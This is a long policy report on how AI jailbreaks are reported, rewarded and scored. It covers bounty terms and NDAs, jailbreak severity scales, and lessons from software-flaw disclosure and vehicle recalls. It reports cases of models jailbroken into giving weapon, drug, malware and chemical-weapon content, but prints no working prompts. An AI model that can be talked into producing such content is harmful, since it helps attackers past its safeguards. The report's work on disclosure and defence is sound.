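Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts applications all year. Anthropic invites successful applicants through HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may tell people that the programme exists, but terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote forbid them to reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

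The rewards go only to people who achieve something difficult. An earlier programme, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty*, offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk subject. A hypothetical researcher with a 5% chance of winning $15,000 for 100 hours of work would earn $7.50 an hour on average. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

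Proving that a jailbreak works can also be hard. Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws pays only for reports with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Such a rule is harder to meet with a jailbreak, because a prompt that worked once may fail when sent again.

In mid-2026 Anthropic opened a second HackerOne programme, for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, with very different terms. It doesn't pay for reports, and anyone can submit one without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

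Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the open programme after the US government had restricted Fable 5 over a reported bypass. Anthropic also has some reason to be more secretive about biology, because defenders can repair software after learning of a flaw, while protecting people from a new pathogen could take far longer. That doesn't explain why Anthropic forbids people who find a jailbreak from describing it even in general terms after the company has fixed it.

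Three other large developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they have such programmes at all. Gemini users can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content, but neither route lets them describe the method that produced the answer. xAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper's report to that address got only an automated reply, although it included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

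### When a jailbreak works on several companies' models

If a jailbreak works on several developers' models, reporting it to only one leaves the others exposed. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to report separately to every affected organisation. It is unclear whether the NDAs for the weapons bounties allow researchers to do the same with a jailbreak.

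The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws to the software's makers since 1988, offers another way to report a jailbreak. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreak techniques that worked on services from several competing companies. In July 2026 researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to the centre. The tool is at an early stage, and the centre can't make developers respond.

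Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement its member companies signed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on how much the members use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to OpenAI ever reaches Google.

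Some people who find jailbreaks publish them without first reporting them to the developer. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it announced a $500,000 contest for people who reported new risks. Pliny the Liberator instead posted on X that the models were already jailbroken and had produced content about drugs, weapons and malware, as Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reported. A private report would have helped OpenAI with later models but could not have protected the copies that people had already downloaded.

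Publishing a jailbreak before reporting it to the developer does more harm when only the developer hosts the model, because the developer could have patched the jailbreak before attackers learned of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks.

### The argument over secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that bounty programmes need some secrecy, but they object to secrecy without a time limit because it prevents governments and the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies repair them. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". They add that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and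 have a reason to grade them low because a successful universal jailbreak is embarrassing.

Much of the evidence comes from the published terms and the two writers' own experience. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release, so he has better access than almost any independent researcher. Yet he finds that companies dispute the severity of his findings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. His experience is good evidence that reporting is unpredictable, but it can't show how many serious jailbreaks go unreported as a result.

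Their suggestion that companies ignore reports for fear of lawsuits is less well supported. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, although it later retreated from that position. OpenAI evidently cares about liability, but neither the scholars' warning nor the testimony shows that any developer left a jailbreak report unanswered for that reason.

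Companies could adopt some of the remedies just by changing their terms. NDAs could still cover full prompts and harmful answers but let finders describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a deadline passes. They could also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading rules, let an independent expert hear appeals, and keep bounties open all year for a wider range of harms.

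Their larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade reports by one standard and notify every affected developer at the same time. After a limited period of secrecy, it would help finders publish and pay them from a fund that developers finance. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues had made a similar case in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which called for standard reports of AI flaws, legal protection for good-faith testers and a shared system for passing reports to all affected companies.

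CNAS proposes giving much of this work to the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, and the National Security Agency would receive reports, assess them and authorise publication. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Either arrangement would spare finders from approaching each company separately, but it would also create a store of unpatched jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal.

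Google says it has no disclosure programme because such repairs are slow. But a company that can't fix a jailbreak quickly can still use a report, for example to watch for the technique in its traffic. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 shows that a developer can take reports from strangers without requiring them to stay silent. That programme covers only cybersecurity, though, so it is a poor test of how this would work for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons.

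### Legal risk to researchers

Testing a commercial model for jailbreaks usually breaks its terms of use, which forbid attempts to obtain harmful content. The company can ban the researcher's account, and the researcher may also worry about being sued. Many programmes for reporting software flaws offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these promises may not protect jailbreak research, because the programmes often exclude jailbreaks.

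Copyright law adds to the uncertainty in the United States. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, such as the one that lets phone owners jailbreak their devices. In October 2024 the Librarian refused an exemption for research on generative AI, after the Copyright Office found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption wouldn't have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

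That leaves companies to provide much of the protection. HackerOne's records now list an AI safe harbour separately from the general one. In the record for an older Anthropic programme, now closed to new reports, the general safe harbour is listed but the AI entry is blank, possibly only because nobody updated it. A researcher who joins a bounty programme gets clearer permission to test, which gives the developer more power to insist on an NDA.

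### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). The level depends on four scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
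| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It adds nothing | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One software flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works almost at once |
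| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted finder keeps | Already public |

Capability gain, the first axis, depends on how useful the output is to someone who knows about hacking, while ease of weaponisation, the third, depends on how much the attacker needs to know about language models. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can operate may still give experienced hackers something new. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model lists 100 software flaws and only five are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the five.

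Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so if "several" means four, a critical jailbreak is 4³ = 64 times as serious as a low one. Scales like this are logarithmic, and on a logarithmic scale adding scores has the same effect as multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(a × b) = log a + log b.

A jailbreak that gives attackers twice as much help on three times as many tasks would then be six times as serious. This is only a rough justification, because Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit" and nobody has measured the underlying quantities.

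Adding the scores would also overrate a well-known, simple and very broad jailbreak that only yields information anyone can look up, because it would score high on three of the four axes. The draft therefore stops the calculation when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

In every other case, assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if it became much more dangerous when combined with another unpatched jailbreak. This rule prevents a company from assigning a lower level than the total score gives, but the company can still choose low scores for the separate axes, particularly capability gain, which leaves a lot of room for judgement.

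Because discoverability counts toward severity, a jailbreak gets a higher score once somebody posts it online. That makes sense when a developer is deciding how fast to respond, but it would be a perverse basis for bounties, since a researcher who kept the jailbreak secret would earn less than one who published it.

### How Log4Shell drops to zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and the example assumes that a jailbroken model found it that month, when no other tool could. The jailbreak would get a serious rating because it would have given attackers a way into a vast number of systems.

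Now suppose someone jailbreaks a current model and it finds the same flaw, Log4Shell. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. The calculation stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, but the attacker now has better ways to find the flaw without it.

This way of measuring keeps developers from treating every bypass as an emergency. But ratings go out of date, and assessors have to know what other tools on the market can do. If they counted a rival's jailbroken model as an existing tool, two equally dangerous models could each lower the other's rating.

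A single output can also be misleading about a jailbreak's severity. A technique that gets a model to find a known flaw such as Log4Shell might also get it to find an unknown one, so assessors need to try the technique on tasks that existing tools can't do. The bypass that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 would apparently rate CJS-0, because Anthropic found that much weaker models could write the same exploit. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, which is a good reason to have somebody else do the scoring.

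### Other ways to score a jailbreak

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in AI models, had already devised a numerical score. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD).

All four variables run from 0 to 1. BV is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT, for "retargetability", is the share of subjects it works on, and FD, for "fidelity", is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality, so it scores 6.95.

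The weights can place a jailbreak that works on one model above one that works on many. Suppose 0DIN tests 15 models from six companies. A jailbreak that works on one model, but on every subject and with perfect answers, scores about 6.5. One that works on all 15 models, but on one subject and with answers of 50% quality, scores 5.5, because 0DIN sets RT to zero when a technique doesn't transfer between subjects.

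0DIN measures the quality of answers with standard tests on illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and copyright. To qualify for a bounty, an answer must score at least 70%, or 80% on the copyright test, which checks how much of a passage from the first Harry Potter book the model reproduces. The jailbreak must also work on at least one model from a developer other than xAI, Mistral and Cohere, whose models 0DIN considers too easy to break.

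The copyright test shows how much 0DIN's score differs from Anthropic's. A perfect copy of a page from a Harry Potter book earns full marks for fidelity, even though it gives an attacker nothing they couldn't get from a library. Because much of 0DIN's score comes from counting and automated checks, it is more useful for comparing techniques than for deciding whether a government should worry about a jailbreak.

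CNAS proposed a third set of criteria in June 2026, before Anthropic published its full draft. The criteria overlap with the other two sets but add "depth", which covers whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, throughout a conversation or during a long agentic task.

| What the assessor considers | Anthropic | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the output | Capability gain | Unlocks | Fidelity, whether or not the information is new |
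| Range of subjects or tasks | Breadth | Universality | Retargetability |
| Skill needed to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Partly under diffusion | No score |
| How widely people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | No score |
| Conversations and agents | No separate score | Depth | No score |
| Number of models affected | No separate score | A separate test before rating | Two scores, for companies and models |

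CNAS also ties the severity rating to a response. A minor jailbreak might need only a patch, while more serious ones could justify wider changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, at the extreme, closing public access. CNAS doesn't assign numbers to its criteria, so two officials could easily disagree about how to rate a given jailbreak.

### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes a shared language, particularly since jailbreaks are unlikely to disappear. It cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. But it warns that many organisations misused CVSS by fixing the flaws that scored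 highest, even though the score doesn't show whether attackers are using them. According to research it cites, choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random.

Security teams now have tools other than CVSS for deciding which flaws to fix first. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a particular flaw in the next 30 days. Teams using it can reduce risk as much as they would with a CVSS-based strategy, with an eighth of the work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a method that takes account of actual attacks and how exposed a system is.

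A similar forecast for jailbreaks would be hard to build. The software forecast uses reports from many security companies that observe attacks across the internet. Attempts to jailbreak a closed model mostly appear in its developer's logs, so developers would have to share far more than they publish now.

The same jailbreak can also have very different consequences depending on the product. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live computer systems. Anthropic's axes cover the technique and what it unblocks, but not what a business has connected to the model. Each business would have to adjust the rating for its own product, and experience with CVSS suggests that most won't.

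Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, because developers shouldn't control the ratings of their own failures. Its first choice is OWASP, the nonprofit behind a widely used list of software risks. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers other problems, such as corrupted training data. The article acknowledges that its writer has a stake in this recommendation as a founding member of the OWASP project. People from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, though the project has members from government agencies, banks and universities too.

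So far, the industry has mostly done this work itself. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four criteria. A common system could spare governments from translating between companies' ratings, but the Forum's members are the companies whose models it would rate.

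## How governments have handled known flaws in software

Many proposals for handling jailbreaks, such as common severity scores and a central clearinghouse, come from software security, where governments have been trying policies since 1988. The evidence on how well these policies work is uneven, partly because nobody can count the attacks that a policy prevented.

### Coordination after the Morris worm

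In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It exploited several weaknesses, including a bug in a mail program and easily guessed passwords. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too slow to use. By a common estimate, it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online. Administrators at different universities worked out fixes but had trouble sharing them, because many had disconnected from the network to protect themselves.

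Within weeks DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon as a single place to call in the next emergency. It published a warning about each flaw once a fix was ready, but some software makers took a very long time to produce one.

In 1993, frustrated researchers began publishing flaws in full on a new mailing list, Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code. Supporters of full disclosure argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already and that companies acted only when publicly embarrassed. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" in 2001, because published code helped people who could never have written it themselves.

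Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that depends on a deadline. In 2000 the CERT centre began publishing flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch existed. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. Publishing flaws seems to put pressure on software makers to fix them. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The main jailbreak bounties have open-ended non-disclosure agreements, which remove that pressure.

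### Names and scores

In the 1990s, security products from different companies often used different names for the same flaw. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list in 1999 to give each publicly known flaw one identifier. A hospital can use the identifier to check whether the flaw in a news story is the one its scanner found. The list has become basic infrastructure, but it has depended on one funder. In April 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, extended MITRE's government contract only hours before it would have lapsed.

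CVSS, the scoring system on which Anthropic modelled its jailbreak scale, combines the damage a flaw can do with how easily an attacker can use it. In version 3.1, for a flaw that affects only the component containing it, the calculation is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

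C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. If all three are zero, the score is zero. The other four variables cover where the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must do something, such as open a file. For a flaw that gives complete control to anyone on the internet, with no login and no help from a user, the impact is 5.87 and the exploitability is 3.89, so the score is 9.8. If the attacker needs local access to the machine, AV falls from 0.85 to 0.55 and the score drops to 8.4.

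This basic score doesn't account for actual attacks or how many people run the software, so a flaw in an obscure program can outrank one that criminals exploit every day. Version 4, from 2023, replaced the formula with a lookup table based on expert rankings, but its basic score has the same limitations.

### Permission to look for flaws

Morris was the first person a jury convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation and has no general exception for good intentions, so it could also cover a researcher who tests a company's website without asking.

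The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans getting around technical locks, created another risk for researchers. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and several colleagues withdrew a conference paper on weaknesses in music watermarks after the recording industry suggested that publishing it could break this law. They presented the work later that year, but other researchers learned from the episode to consult a lawyer before publishing.

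The law's three-year exemptions have gradually reduced the risk. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, won the exemption for phone jailbreaking over Apple's objections. The Copyright Office decided that Apple was mainly worried about its reputation and its control over the iPhone, which copyright doesn't protect. A broader exemption for security research followed in 2015, at first only for certain devices, such as consumer products and cars. Officials removed that limit in 2018. These exemptions let people get past a lock, but don't give them a general right to distribute tools for doing so.

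In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer fraud charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing for a security flaw, try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify. Prosecutions of well-meaning researchers were already rare, so the policy probably did more to reduce fear than to change outcomes in court. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It is uncertain whether a chatbot's vulnerability to jailbreaks counts as a security flaw under the policy.

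### Flaws that governments keep

Intelligence agencies have a reason to want some flaws left unfixed, because they can exploit them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA's secrecy had left Windows users exposed for years, but the victims also hadn't installed the two-month-old patch.

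In November 2017 the White House published the rules of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the government uses to decide whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it secret. An agency that learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known submits it with a recommendation, and other agencies have five business days to object. If they can't settle the disagreement, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying and law enforcement against the number of people who use the software and the chance that someone else will find the flaw. Each year it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. Flaws that the government obtained under some agreements with foreign partners or private companies can stay outside the process.

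The case for keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how soon others would find it. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 attack tools for unknown flaws in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw within five years would be 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25%. If AI tools raised the yearly rate to 30%, the five-year chance would be about 83%, and secrecy would be much harder to justify. Outsiders can't easily check how the board makes these judgements. The government has said it revealed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept.

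China gives the state earlier access to flaws. Since September 2021, it has required makers of networked products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also restrict publication before a patch is ready and forbid people to send details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. They encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry but don't require it.

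An early test of the new rules was Log4Shell, a flaw that an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found in November 2021. The engineer reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains the affected software, in line with coordinated disclosure. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso traced how flaws reported to the ministry could reach organisations that work with China's intelligence service. The service could then use the flaws before they are patched, but this evidence doesn't show how often it does.

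### Patch deadlines for US agencies

A patch protects only the people who install it. In November 2021, *BOD 22-01* (CISA, 2021) established a public catalogue of flaws that attackers were already using and required civilian federal agencies to fix them. Agencies had two weeks to fix newer flaws and six months for those with CVE numbers from before 2021. They had to report their progress, but according to SecurityWeek the order didn't penalise those that missed a deadline.

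The catalogue seems to have changed what agencies fixed first. In 2023 CISA reported that agencies repaired listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on systems exposed to the internet. Some of that difference would probably exist without the order, since sensible administrators fix flaws under attack first. Moving staff to listed flaws may also have delayed other repairs.

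Organisations in general, most of which the order doesn't bind, do worse. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. According to the security company Tenable, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The number of flaws and the speed of attacks were also changing, so these figures don't show that the catalogue failed. Heaton also quotes an estimate by Checkmarx, which sells security software, that the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers fell from 840 days in 2018 to less than two. Even if that estimate is far off, a typical organisation that takes 43 days would patch well after the attacks had begun.

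In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new order, BOD 26-04, which tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. Inside Privacy reports that CISA linked the change to AI, which helps people find more flaws and gives defenders less time to repair them. Executive Gov lists four questions that now determine the deadline:

1. Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
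2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
4. Does the attack give partial or complete control?

An agency has three days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade to patch a flaw, depending on the answers, as Chen (2026) explained for the Taiwanese news site iThome. The three-day limit applies, for example, to an exposed system with a listed flaw if the attack is easy to automate or gives complete control. An agency that can't patch in time can switch the system off or disconnect it from the internet. Under the older order, most deadlines for listed flaws were between 14 and 21 days.

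Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to put the whole system in place. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its suppliers to adopt matching rules. It is therefore too early to judge the shorter deadlines. A rushed patch can break a working system, so agencies may have to accept more failures in return for fixing flaws sooner.

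### Duties on manufacturers

Patch deadlines for users don't help when a manufacturer never supplies a patch. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Its operators used devices like these to flood a company that directs internet traffic, which made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. Most camera owners noticed nothing, so they had little reason to demand better security.

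Since April 2024 the UK has banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network. Manufacturers must also publish a way to report flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum for that period, so a company can comply by offering a very short one, provided it tells buyers. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

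The EU's Cyber Resilience Act became law in 2024. From December 2027, makers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU must design them securely and fix flaws throughout a support period. That period must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

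The act set an earlier date, 11 September 2026, for manufacturers to begin reporting flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Reports go through a single platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Stage | Deadline for a report about an exploited flaw |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the exploitation |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after it learns of the exploitation |
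| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |

In 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the EU's proposed reporting duty would let governments collect unpatched flaws, which spies might use and hackers might steal. The final law lets a national team delay passing on a report when there are good security reasons. The EU duty is also narrower than China's, because it applies only once someone is exploiting the flaw. By then at least one attacker knows about the flaw, which weakens the case for secrecy, although a leak could still reveal it to many more.

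Less than three months of reports would be too little to show whether the reporting duty speeds up repairs. The number of reports won't show this either, since a rise could mean more attacks or just better compliance. The time between the early warning and a working patch would be a more useful measure.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a free programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their CVSS severity score as 9.2.

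| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | PHP's maintainers learn of one flaw around the time of an outside audit, but don't agree on a fix |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif reports both flaws |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit them |
| 19–20 October | Rumours and technical details spread online |
| 21 October | One supplier releases the fix early, then PHP releases it to everyone |
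| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its catalogue and gives agencies three days |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws, including one that the first PHP2Shell repair had left open |

The delay after 2024 had several causes. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes a two-month review, commissioned by a German public agency, whose budget limited how much code the auditors could examine. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that every proposed repair risked breaking other software or creating new problems. PHP's security team worked by consensus, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Work on a fix therefore stopped and started for months.

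AI tools changed that calculation. Researchers used services from Anthropic and OpenAI to examine PHP code in 2026, and Calif's report showed how dangerous its flaws were. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. When several teams find the same flaws within months, an intelligence agency or a criminal could plausibly find them too, so RAND's estimate of 5.7% a year may now be much too low.

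The public patch came 71 days after the August report, later than the CERT centre's 45 days but within Google's 90. During that time the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, gave the fix early to large web hosts and software distributors so they could protect many sites at once. Each additional recipient also made a leak more likely. If 50 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%.

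Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that word of the vulnerabilities spread a day before the planned date. Calif had mistakenly posted a video of its attack working, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. A forum user also admitted to breaking the embargo without knowing there was one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day but couldn't publish the patch immediately because it was still preparing the files.

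Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software, then released the fix to its own customers before the agreed time. The foundation complained that attackers could study Chainguard's files while everyone else waited for the fix. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified acting early. Barnes (2026) argued in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports were unconvincing.

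InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the patches, which gives Lorenc some support. Somebody outside the trusted organisations evidently knew about the flaws. But a single early attempt suggests that only a few skilled attackers knew, while releasing the fix early could have helped many more. Releasing it to every PHP user at once would have been easier to justify.

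The mass attacks that many people feared didn't follow. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (Hale, 2026) reported that CISA had not yet seen any attacks at that point. Five days later, CISA listed the flaws as exploited, but *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) notes that the agency's definition includes failed attempts. It adds that two security companies had announced successful attacks and then withdrawn the claims. Several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by 25 October, but the largest hosts had already had the fix for days.

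By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known attacks doesn't show whether it did, because the emergency response may have prevented others. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) credits both coordinated disclosure and luck, because the two flaws were hard to exploit. If they had been easier to exploit, working attack code might have appeared on the day of the leak, before most users had a patch to install.

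By 27 October, about 10 million of 42 million internet-facing PHP services (24%) had the patch. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get it, partly because the PHP project no longer updates versions older than 8.2. Downloaded copies of AI models may also never receive fixes.

Servers that had the October patch still needed another. In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that part of the original fix was incomplete. Days later, Arghire (2026) described in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* a flaw that reopened the same route into a server. Whittaker notes that reports of PHP bugs are rising while the number of contributors has stayed about the same. AI may therefore add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws unless it also helps maintainers write and check fixes.

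## Recalls, export controls and suppressed research in other technologies

Regulators have overseen recalls of cars and heart implants with known flaws and have restricted exports of encryption they considered too strong. Courts have decided whether companies could stop researchers from publishing flaws in locks and smart cards. Each approach could serve as a model for handling jailbreaks, but only if language models resemble these older technologies in relevant ways.

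### Recalls of cars and pacemakers

On 21 July 2015 a magazine article described how two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken control of a moving Jeep from miles away. They could affect its brakes, steering, throttle and ignition. They got in through the entertainment system, which had a cellular connection and a communications port that the manufacturer had left open by mistake. The system accepted commands from anyone who could reach the port.

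Fiat Chrysler had known about the port for 18 months. According to the chronology FCA US (2015) gave the regulator, an outside firm's test found the weakness in January 2014. The company began correcting new cars that July but didn't release an update for older ones until 16 July 2015. Miller and Valasek had shared their research with the company in advance. Even so, owners at first had to download the fix themselves or take their vehicle to a dealer, according to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears* (2015).

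The response was much faster once the article appeared. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, asked for a recall the same day, and Fiat Chrysler agreed two days later to recall about 1.4 million vehicles. By then the phone company Sprint had blocked the port on its network. The long-range attack depended on that network, as CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015) notes, so the block protected every car without the owners doing anything, but updating the cars took about two years.

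| Date of Fiat Chrysler's report | Vehicles dealt with | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| January 2017 | 1,391,145 | 98% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

These figures, from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), include some cars that turned out not to need the repair.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the agency's investigation, concluded that the two fixes appeared to have removed the remote route to the car's controls. Investigators reviewed 30 reports of suspected hacking, 26 of them submitted after the article, and confirmed none. Nobody had confirmed a criminal attack before the recall either, so the lack of attacks afterwards doesn't show how many the recall prevented.

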